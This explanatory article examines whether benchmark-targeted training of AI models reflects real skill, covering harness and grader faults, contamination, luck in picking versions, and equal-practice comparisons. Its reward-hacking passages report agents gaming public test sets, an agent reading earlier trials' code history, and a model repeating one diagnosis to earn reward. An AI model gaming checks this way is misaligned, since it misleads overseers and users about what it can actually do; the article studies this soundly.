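# Training AI models to reach a benchmark score, and whether the score reflects real skill

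## What a benchmark score measures and how training can raise it

Benchmark-targeted training means repeatedly changing an AI model, its instructions or the software around it to raise its score on a chosen benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies cite benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and researchers use them to track how fast AI is improving. A higher score may mean that the model has become better at the kind of work the tasks represent. It may also come from practice with the test's format, answers the model saw during training, a loophole in the scoring, or luck, and the score alone is not enough to tell these causes apart from real improvement.

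Older benchmarks mostly consisted of questions with short answers. Many newer ones test agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). An agent can fail in many more ways than a model that answers a single question, and its developer has many more things to adjust.

### From one task to a score

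Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contains an invented task that shows the parts of an evaluation. A program lets anyone log in by leaving the password field empty. The agent receives the program's code and an instruction to fix the fault. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and at some point stops. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the agent solved the task. Here the core of the grader is two small test programs. One tries to log in with an empty password and the other with a "null" password (no value at all, which software treats differently from an empty one). The repaired program must reject both.

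Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, follows the same pattern. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares each task to a timed exam with five parts: a written instruction, an environment (a sealed-off computer with the necessary files and programs), a known correct solution, a test that runs after the agent stops, and limits on time, memory and processing power. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which presents a model of that name, counts a task as solved only if every test passes. The score is the share of the 89 tasks solved, with one attempt, called a trial, at each. An agent that blocked the empty password but not the null one would get no credit for the task. Solving 40 tasks gives a score of 44.9%, and each further task adds about 1.1 points.

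This pass rate hides some variation, because an agent may solve a task on one trial and fail it on the next. If an agent succeeds in 75% of trials, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three of three trials and about a 98% chance of succeeding in at least one. A developer could honestly report any of these figures, so readers need to know the number of trials and the rule for combining them to interpret a score.

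A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and runs its actions. Buchanan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Terminus-2, the plain harness that comes with the benchmark. At the standard time limits, the model scored about 20 points higher in Codex. When the researchers extended the limits by a factor of up to 32, most of the gap closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had lowered the scores mostly by slowing the models down, so they ran out of time.

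Graders can also be faulty. In one Terminal-Bench task, query-optimize, the agent has to make a slow database query run faster. The grader required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instruction did not mention, so an agent could follow the instruction and still fail. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks. After they repaired them, pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to over 50%, mostly because the old graders had rejected valid solutions. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research results. The grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the grader's faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

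A benchmark score describes the combined performance of a model, a harness, a grader and a set of limits. To judge whether it reflects "real capability", we first need to define that term. A workable definition is performance over a stated range of tasks under stated conditions. "Good at the command line" is too vague to check, but we could measure the share of working programmers' routine terminal jobs that a model completes within an hour in a given harness. That result may be quite different from the model's Terminal-Bench score. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, argues that the tasks in earlier terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers actually do, so a high score may be a poor guide to routine work. Although this criticism comes from a rival, it is fair to test it.

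### The training loop

Suppose a developer has an agent that scores 45% and wants 60%. The developer runs the benchmark and reads the transcripts of the failed trials, which record each step the agent took. Some failures are grading errors. The rest fall into groups. For example, the agent may often declare the job finished without running the program it has just edited, or lose track of which folder it is in. The developer then changes something that might fix the most common failure, runs the benchmark again, and keeps the change if the score went up. The developer returns to the transcripts and repeats the process until the score reaches 60%.

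A developer can change four main things to raise a score. The first is the training data. In fine-tuning, the developer further trains an existing model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as transcripts in which a stronger model runs the program before stopping. The second is the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model tries many tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that earned more reward. If the reward is simply the grader's verdict, any fault in the grader directly affects what the model learns. The other two changes leave the weights alone. The developer can rewrite the agent's instructions, including skill files that it loads before a task, or improve the harness, for instance by adding a tool that always displays the current folder.

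*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-scale effort to raise a benchmark score by fine-tuning. The team, at Nvidia, converted about 226,000 existing problems in mathematics, coding and software repair into Terminal-Bench's format. They also used a language model to generate new terminal tasks, many combining three to five basic skills from a prepared list, which gave another 264,000 examples. A strong model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked through the tasks, and the team fine-tuned three smaller Qwen3 models on its transcripts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the smallest model rose from 2.5% to 13.0%, the middle one from 4.0% to 20.2%, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters (weights), from 3.4% to 27.4%.

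To get there, they compared many training recipes. Keeping every transcript from the invented tasks, including the failures, gave the smallest model 12.4%, against 5.1% when they kept only the successful ones. Mixing all the data together gave 13.0%, against 10.4% for training in two stages. They scored these recipes on Terminal-Bench 2.0 itself, so they used the same benchmark to choose a recipe and to measure the final result.

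This matters even if no benchmark task enters the training data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes repeated testing as a closed feedback loop between the developer and the test set. Each new version of the model depends on how earlier versions did on the test tasks, so the developer's choices leak information about those tasks into the model. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds more generally that once people make a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the version that critics of benchmarks fear, in which researchers gradually build models that exploit quirks of the test data.

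The standard protection is to hold some tasks out of training and out of the choice between versions, and to use them only for the final test. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), in which AI agents do the improving, divides Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 development tasks and 53 held-out tasks, with a similar mix of difficulty in each set. The agents could work only with the development tasks, of which the starting version solved 21, or 58.33%. Developers can easily lose this protection by going back for another round of improvement after a disappointing held-out score, which turns the held-out tasks into development tasks.

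### Five sources of a higher score

Ideally, training raises a benchmark score by making the agent more capable in general. An agent that has learned to run a program after editing it, and to consider unusual inputs such as a null password, will do better on the login task and on software that isn't in any benchmark.

Task familiarity is practice with a test's format and type of question, without having seen its items. The Terminus-2 harness requires the model to reply in a fixed structure, with separate fields for analysis, plan, commands and whether the task is complete. A model that keeps getting the structure wrong can fail tasks it could otherwise do. Familiarity can also mean learning what a particular judge prefers. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*,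 trained models with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions. Raising the Arena share of the training data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Such a gain may reflect real skill, if practice removed a handicap that had hidden it, or only a style that helps on the test. Giving every model the same practice before the test is one way to remove the effect of familiarity from a comparison.

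A model can also remember particular items when benchmark tasks or their solutions are in its training data. This is called contamination, and it happens easily because benchmarks and discussions of them are on the public internet. Pi and colleagues guarded against it by deleting any training prompt that shared a run of 14 consecutive words or word pieces with a Terminal-Bench task. This method catches copies but misses paraphrases, as Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of earlier work in *BAITBENCH*.

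Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. In the login example, an agent could make the program refuse every login. Both tests would pass because the empty and null passwords would no longer work, but correct passwords would fail too. Real cases tend to be subtler. For example, Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the record of code changes left by earlier trials.

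Prasad and colleagues built three tasks to measure this behaviour. In each, an agent writes a program that predicts values from a table of numbers, and its orders are to get the best score on a public test set. The researchers also keep a hidden set. In one task the rows come from "entities", such as users or devices, and the value to predict is

y = β·x + b + noise,

where x is the row's measurements, β the weights that an honest program can learn, and b an offset peculiar to the entity. The measurements give no clue to b. But the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up the offset by averaging that entity's known values. The hidden set contains only new entities, and the trick is worthless there. In another task every label is a coin flip, so no honest method can expect to beat 50%.

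Two language models acting as judges classed 57.1% of runs across seven agents as reward hacking, including 82.5% of runs on the entity task and 16.3% on the coin flips. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. In the coin-flip runs classed as hacking, accuracy was typically 25 points lower on the hidden set than on the public one, compared with half a point lower in the other runs. The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so this gap does not independently confirm their verdicts. The label is also debatable for runs without the warning, because the agents had been told to raise the public score and the entity names were in the table. The experiment does show how far a public score can rise without any real gain in skill.

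Luck is the remaining source. If a developer tests many versions and keeps the highest scorer, that version is probably one for which the test happened to go well. The sources behave differently once the tasks change:

| Source of the gain | Held-out tasks from the same benchmark | Real work |
|---|---|---|
| Broader ability | Survives | Survives, as far as the work resembles what the model learned |
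| Task familiarity | Survives | Survives if the work shares the format, or if the format was hiding a skill; otherwise fades |
| Memory of particular items | Disappears | Disappears, except where the same problem comes up again |
| Reward hacking | Survives if the held-out tasks share the loophole; otherwise disappears | Does not get the work done |
| Luck in choosing a version | Disappears | Disappears |

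Overfitting is improvement on the practised tasks that does not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. Held-out tasks are good at exposing it, whether it comes from memory or luck. They are much worse at exposing gains that come from familiarity or from a loophole in a shared grader. For example, an agent that has learned to satisfy careless tests will also satisfy the careless tests in the held-out tasks. A gain can therefore appear on held-out tasks and still be useless, and only a comparison with work outside the benchmark will reveal that.

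### Reaching a target by luck

A model's benchmark score depends partly on luck. If a model truly solves 50% of tasks of a certain kind and is tested on 100 of them, the number it solves behaves like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. It averages 50, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The chance of solving 60 or more is about 2.8%, so the model will rarely reach a developer's target of 60% by luck on a single test.

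Now suppose the developer makes 20 versions, none better than the original, and their results are independent. Each version misses the 60% target with probability 0.9716, so all 20 miss with probability 0.9716²⁰, or about 56%. That leaves a 44% chance that at least one reaches the target. The highest of 20 independent draws lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version's average score is 50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%. Its expected score on 100 fresh tasks is still 50%, because the extra nine points came entirely from selecting the highest score. A developer who kept making versions until one hit the target would need about 35 on average, and would be certain to succeed eventually.

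This is a bad case because it assumes that the versions' results are independent. Versions of one model usually descend from the same starting point, so they tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If all 20 give identical results, testing 20 versions is the same as testing one, so the chance of reaching 60% falls back to 2.8% and the best score averages 50%. Otherwise, if r is the correlation between the results of any two versions, the best score averages roughly 50 + 1.87 × 5 × √(1 − r). With r at 0.5, that is about 57%, and the chance that some version reaches 60% is still about 23%, so the correlation has to be high to remove most of the inflation.

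Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 programs that label photographs from ImageNet, a large image benchmark, and found that their mistakes were highly correlated. On average, two programs were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. The paper also explains that for k versions fixed in advance and n test items, the gap between measured and true scores can grow like √(log k / n), so going from 20 versions to 400 widens it by a factor of only 1.4. If the developer uses earlier results to design later versions, the worst case is √(k / n), and the same increase widens the gap by a factor of about 4.5. Once there are as many versions as test items, the worst-case bound no longer guarantees anything about the gap.

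Reusing a test set seems to cause severe overfitting only rarely. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit entries repeatedly against a public ranking and a separate test set, used once, decides the winner. This is evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Goodhart's law, at least for test set reuse. It is less reassuring for agents, because their benchmarks can be much smaller, which makes scores noisier. The ImageNet test in Mania and colleagues' study has 50,000 images, so a score has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. For an agent that solves half of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the standard deviation is about 5 points.

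Luck adds an estimated one point or so to the winner's score on current benchmarks, and sometimes more. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They used every model's results on the same sampled tasks, so the method accounts for the correlation between models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects, they estimated that luck inflated the top score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. As a check, they picked the winner on half the tasks of each of 14 benchmarks and rescored it on the other half. The winner's score changed by 2.4 points on average. This figure is larger partly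 because half a benchmark is a noisier test. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

Luck affects scores in a second way, because an agent's results vary even on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Scores still varied when they set the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but if the tasks happen to suit one version, only new tasks can correct for that.

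Developers test many versions of a model and pick the best scorer. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. The site let a few favoured companies test multiple versions privately and publish only the score they liked best.

Luck cannot explain every gain, though. The largest model that Pi and colleagues trained gained 24 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. At its starting score of 3.4%, the standard deviation on 89 tasks is only about 2 points, so picking the best of any plausible number of equally weak versions would not produce that gain. It is unclear how much of the gain came from broader ability and how much from familiarity with the benchmark's format, which the training tasks copied exactly. The gains were also very uneven across categories. The model rose from 5% to 50% on data processing and from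 zero to 50% on tasks about training other models, but it stayed at zero in mathematics and fell from 2.9% to zero in scientific computing. Some of these categories contain only four tasks, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

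## Giving weak and strong models the same practice before the test

Giving two models the same practice before a test can show how much of one model's lead came from task familiarity, because practice should shrink that part of the lead and leave most of what came from ability. Moritz Hardt and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen have developed this method since 2024. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests with short, easily marked answers, and there is very little comparable work on agents.

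### New questions in an old format

An older way to check a suspicious score is to write new questions. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems. In one of them, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to work out how many pages he writes in a year. By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95%. The problems were public, so many researchers suspected that models had memorised some of them.

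Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested this suspicion with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. For each one, a writer looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote a new problem that needed about the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw it out if the answers differed.

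A new test is only useful here if it is as hard as the old one. The team showed people four old problems and one new one and paid them for spotting the new one. People picked correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test, GSM1k, is slightly easier if anything.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families lost points at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families did so to a lesser extent. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models scored about the same on both tests. So did Mistral Large, the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Mistral is unlikely to have kept the test out of the training data for its largest model alone. The team therefore leaned towards the view that a strong enough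 model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen some of the answers. The models that lost points could still solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved over half of them.

Memorisation explains only part of these drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test problems, which is a sign of having seen them, tended to lose more points, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the worst-affected models showed little sign of having seen the problems. The team suggested that some developers had trained on very similar problems, or had picked whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K. GSM1k can't show how much of a model's score comes from general practice with word problems, because such practice raises scores on both tests.

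### The same practice for older and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) set out to measure that effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test when deciding how to train a model. A developer might mix exam-style questions into the training data, or choose data sources by their effect on benchmark scores. Unlike contamination, this can happen without any benchmark questions entering the training data. The researchers regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude were better prepared. The organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it.

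The study covers 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict text but have not been fine-tuned. The researchers tested them on GSM8K and on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question. They split the models at November 2023 because developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind around then. The older group includes Pythia, Llama 2 and Baichuan, and the newer one includes Qwen 1.5, Gemma and Llama 3. Moving the dividing line to September 2023 or January 2024 made no real difference.

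More computation during training usually means a higher score, so the researchers had to compare older and newer models at equal compute. They fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise.

A is the model's accuracy and r is the score from guessing (25% on MMLU). C is the training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word pieces in the training data. The model only guesses up to a threshold c, and above it accuracy rises at the rate α as log C grows. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

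The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. When they fitted the equation to the new scores, the newer models no longer had a lead on either test. Older models had gained far more from the practice than newer ones, and some had gone from scoring at chance level to scoring well above it.

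A lead that is not statistically significant could still exist. In a related calculation, the researchers estimated the remaining difference at −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K result is therefore compatible with a true lead of up to about 6 points, which would still be less than a third of the original 19.

The result is also about performance for a given amount of training compute, and newer models can be better in other ways. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion. They took similar amounts of compute to train, because the smaller model learned from over seven times as much text, but the smaller one needs much less compute to run.

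### Was it only the format?

The researchers tested their explanation by trying to reproduce the lead using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on the practice data, and the copies outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones. When both groups then received further practice, the difference disappeared again.

The researchers also changed the format of the questions. MMLU questions list four options, and the model picks one. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), usually don't show the options. The evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The lead on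 MMLU vanished when the researchers stopped showing the options.

This is the most convincing part of the study, because the models and the facts stayed the same and there was no extra training. On MMLU, the newer models were mainly better at multiple choice, with little sign that they knew more than older models trained with similar compute. Memorised MMLU questions are unlikely to explain the newer models' lead, since the same lead appeared on other benchmarks.

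The evidence on GSM8K is weaker because there was no similar change of format, and 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model a lot more than how to lay out its answer. The older models may have caught up by learning arithmetic reasoning that the newer ones had already learned in their original training. In that case, the 19-point lead at least partly reflected real skill.

Harder tests gave mixed results. Practice removed the newer models' lead on GPQA and MuSR, which test science knowledge and reasoning. On BBH, another reasoning test, it cut the lead by 40% to 1.5 points, which was no longer significant. But it removed only 19% of the lead on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 33% on the most difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, and both remaining leads were significant. The researchers suspect that their practice material fitted these two tests less well. For example,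 MMLU Pro has up to ten options per question, and the remaining lead was no longer significant when they cut the options to four. This is plausible, but they could give the same kind of explanation for any remaining lead, and these leads could equally reflect a real difference in ability.

### Sudden jumps in ability

On some tests, small models do no better than guessing, but scores rise quickly once models pass a certain size. Researchers call this emergence. It worries people who forecast AI progress, because they can't use small models to predict what larger ones will be able to do.

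Lack of practice seems to explain much of the effect on MMLU. Among the older models, scores started to rise above guessing at about 10²² operations of training compute, roughly the level of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After practice with 64,000 questions, the rise began with about 17 times less compute, at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which is around the level of the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Scores also became much easier to predict, with a straight-line fit on the logarithm of compute explaining 63% of the variation before practice and 95% after.

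The small models had apparently known some of the answers but could not use the multiple-choice format. For instance, they strongly tend to pick option A whatever the question. A forecaster who looked only at their original scores would have concluded that the models had learned nothing.

### Do benchmarks agree after practice?

If unequal practice distorts scores, it should also make benchmarks disagree about which models are best. A model might look strong on one test because its training data resembled that test, and weak on another. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) examined this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. In a method they call train-before-test, they fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then tested each one on that benchmark's usual test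 questions.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time. Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Of the six possible pairs, four are in the same order in both rankings and two are not (A and B, C and D). Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33. If practice changes the second ranking to A, B, D, C, only C and D are still in opposite order, and tau rises to (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, opposite rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0.

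Practice raised the average tau across all benchmark pairs from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from about 24% to about 12% on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. It improved most for some tests that had looked like outliers. NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, had an average tau of 0.23 with the others before practice and 0.74 after it. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only modestly at first, with a tau of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

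The researchers checked whether the benchmark rankings agree after practice only because fine-tuning makes models more alike. Before any practice, they measured how well each model predicted text from 2025 that it could not have seen. For base models, the resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice, with an average tau of 0.78, so the order after practice was largely there beforehand. The agreement was weaker for models that their developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, where tau was 0.51.

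The figure of 0.76 probably overstates somewhat how well the method works. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable test will rank the largest above the smallest. Agreement may be lower for models of similar size, which are harder to rank. The researchers also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The result therefore applies to tests for which practice works.

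### Practice without an answer key

Many benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute can greatly affect a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a method called test-time reinforcement learning alignment, which needs only one solved example.

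The method has two stages. In the first, the model works repeatedly on a single problem with a known answer. It writes 32 solutions at a time, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. This can teach the model to reason towards an answer and present it in a form the program can read, though one problem can't teach it much mathematics.

In the second stage, the model practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the correct answers. It again writes 32 solutions to each question, and solutions that reach the most common answer are rewarded. For example, if 18 solutions give the answer 12, nine give 15 and the other five give various numbers, the training treats 12 as correct. This helps if the most common answer is usually right, but when it is wrong, the training makes the model repeat the mistake more often.

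The first stage can be essential for this reason. When Wang and Heckel skipped it on a medical benchmark that requires a diagnosis from patient records, a small Qwen model ended up answering "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25%. This is reward hacking. Unanimous answers always earn the reward, even if they are wrong, so the easiest way to earn it was to repeat one answer.

Using both stages, Wang and Heckel compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that various research groups had fine-tuned to reason better. In published scores, those versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points on mathematics problems. After all the models had the same practice, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions.

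The base version of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a published score of 0.6% on MATH500, compared with 50.0% for a version trained with a method called Oat-Zero. After the same practice, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, so the gap fell from 49.4 points to 5.8. About 40 points of that fall came from the base model's improvement. The rest came from a lower score for the trained version, perhaps because Wang and Heckel's test conditions differed from those used for the published scores.

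Practice would be a serious problem if it had taught the models the particular questions in the test. Wang and Heckel split MATH500 in half, let models practise on 250 problems and tested them on the other 250. The models scored only slightly lower on the unpractised half than on the practised half, so the gains carry over to new problems of the same kind.

This doesn't prove that the base models had lacked only familiarity. The second stage is also reinforcement learning on mathematics, and many of the fine-tuned versions had come from similar training. Equal scores at the end could mean that those versions had never learned to reason better, or that the base models had now learned the same thing. The reward favours the first explanation. It gives no information about which answers are correct, so the second stage can do little more than make a model do reliably what it already does some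 of the time. That is still useful. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 50% to 80%, a user who asks once will get a correct answer much more often, even if the model could already have found it in a few attempts.

One fine-tuned version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, did keep a consistent lead. It had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, which is called distillation. Wang and Heckel suggest that distillation can add reasoning ability that practice alone does not. Pi and colleagues' terminal agents also learned from a stronger model's work, so their large gains might hold up better than those of models that learned only from their own attempts. An equal-practice comparison would be a good way to test this.

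### What a user gets

Equal practice measures how good models become after training, which Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call their potential. As released, Pythia models score no better than guessing on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5 models do much better. After practice, the two families performed about equally well for their training compute. This is interesting to researchers but of little help to users, who normally receive a model as its developer released it.

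Guanhua Zhang accepts in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that ordinary leaderboards show which model works best immediately, while rankings after practice show which one tends to adapt best to new data. A hospital that plans to fine-tune an open model on its own records should care about the rankings after practice, but ordinary leaderboards are usually more relevant to someone who uses a chatbot through a website.

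Scores after practice are still relevant to ordinary users. The newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared when the format changed, so it would have been a poor guide to work that doesn't look like a multiple-choice exam. The original score can exaggerate how widely a model's advantage applies, while the score after practice can hide a difference that users would notice. The same trade-off arises when small agents trained for a benchmark outscore larger ones that were not. For safety testers, a model's potential can matter more than its performance on release, because they may train it to find the upper limit of a dangerous skill.

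Some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models, so researchers often can't apply the method to the models that most people use. The two Max Planck studies cover open models from 2024 or earlier, with at most 70 billion parameters, all far behind the best models of late 2026. Stronger models may have less to gain from practice, as the newer models in the first study did, but these studies don't show how much less.

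### Rankings and scores

Hardt argues that benchmark rankings can be informative even when the scores are not. The main example is ImageNet, the image benchmark from the study of correlated mistakes. Programs that did better on ImageNet usually did better on other image datasets too, though their scores changed a lot. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main image-recognition designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

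A simple reason is that a harder set of questions can lower every score without changing the order. But the image programs had all learned from the same training data, which is not true of language models. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, practice moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking of 56, and one model moved by 21. Published rankings of language models therefore deserve less trust than the ImageNet rankings did. Train-before-test is meant to restore the equal preparation that made the ImageNet rankings so stable. Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, summarised Hardt's view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

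Rankings also don't show whether a model is good enough to use, since the best model on a list may still fail most of the tasks that a company wants done. A developer who trains an agent until it scores 60% is aiming at an absolute score, which, if Hardt is right, is the part of a benchmark result least likely to hold elsewhere.

### The nearest test with agents

Giving agents equal practice is harder because their tasks take many steps and many benchmarks come without training tasks. Wang and Heckel's majority vote is also poorly suited to writing code, where agreement between several attempts is not a reliable sign that they are correct. Wang and Heckel leave agents to future work.

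The closest experiment is a small one by Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They mainly wanted to test base models as agents without further training. As a check, they also gave four base models the same fine-tuning on 70,000 examples and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems.

| Base model | Solved before practice | Solved after practice | Approximate gain |
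|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 37.5% | 3 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% | 3 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 19.6% | 12 points |
| Gemma4-26B | 7.1% | 18.7% | 12 points |

As in the question-answering studies, the weakest models gained the most. But the order stayed the same, and the best model's lead over the worst fell only from 27 points to 19. If this holds more widely, familiarity explains less of the difference between agents than it does between models on multiple-choice tests. Four models are too few to establish this, however, and the bottom two are less than a point apart. The fine-tuning was also deliberately light, so more practice might have closed more of the gap. Only the test before fine-tuning used an adapted harness and began each task with three steps from a stronger model's attempt, so some of the measured gain, or lack of it, may reflect this difference.

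Format still matters a lot to an untrained agent. On 100 of the software problems, Qwen3.5-35B solved 4% when it had to write everything in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when it used a looser mix of ordinary text and tags. But learning the format is not enough. Qin and colleagues followed one of their own models through its original training. During the second stage, the share of valid commands rose from 80% to 97%, yet the model solved only 10% of the problems at the end of that stage. The next stage added records of agents at work and trained the model on longer texts. The model then solved 27%, and it edited files and tested its changes much more often. Both additions came at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

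*APTBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark for base models, estimates their potential as agents without running them, using fixed questions about tasks such as repairing software. This is much cheaper, but it can't show whether a model would recover from its own mistakes halfway through a task.

Potential is also a poor guide to how an agent will perform on release. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5 solved 34% and 38% of the software problems. The released versions, which their developers had trained further, solved 49% and 74%. The base and released versions ran in different harnesses, so the size of each improvement is uncertain. Still, the gap between the two models grew from about 4 points for the base versions to about 25 for the released ones.

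## Small agents trained for a benchmark against larger agents that were not

A small model trained on a particular set of tasks can outscore a much larger model that has not trained on them. This matters to anyone choosing an agent, because small models are cheap to run. But such a result does not show that the small model is more capable in general. Results from experiments in 2025 and 2026 differ considerably on how far its advantage extends.

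This problem predates agents. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on answers written by ChatGPT. People who compared the results rated the imitators highly, but the imitators improved little or not at all on tests of skills that the training data barely covered. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Style helps an agent less when a program checks its work, so other methods are needed to detect an agent that has learned too narrowly.

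### A 4-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-5 mini

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) tests agents on 37 simple games played on a grid. In one, the agent has to collect a gold key, open a gold door, collect a red key, open a red door and walk to the goal. On each turn it sees the grid as text characters and picks one of six actions: wait, move in one of four directions, or use the object in front of it. The games fall into six categories, and each game has four levels of difficulty. A program generates the layouts, and the test layouts are separate from those meant for training. Each agent plays 25 test layouts of every game at every level, for a total of 3,700 rounds.

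The games award points on different scales, so Berseth converts them to a common one:

score = (agent − random) / (reference − random).

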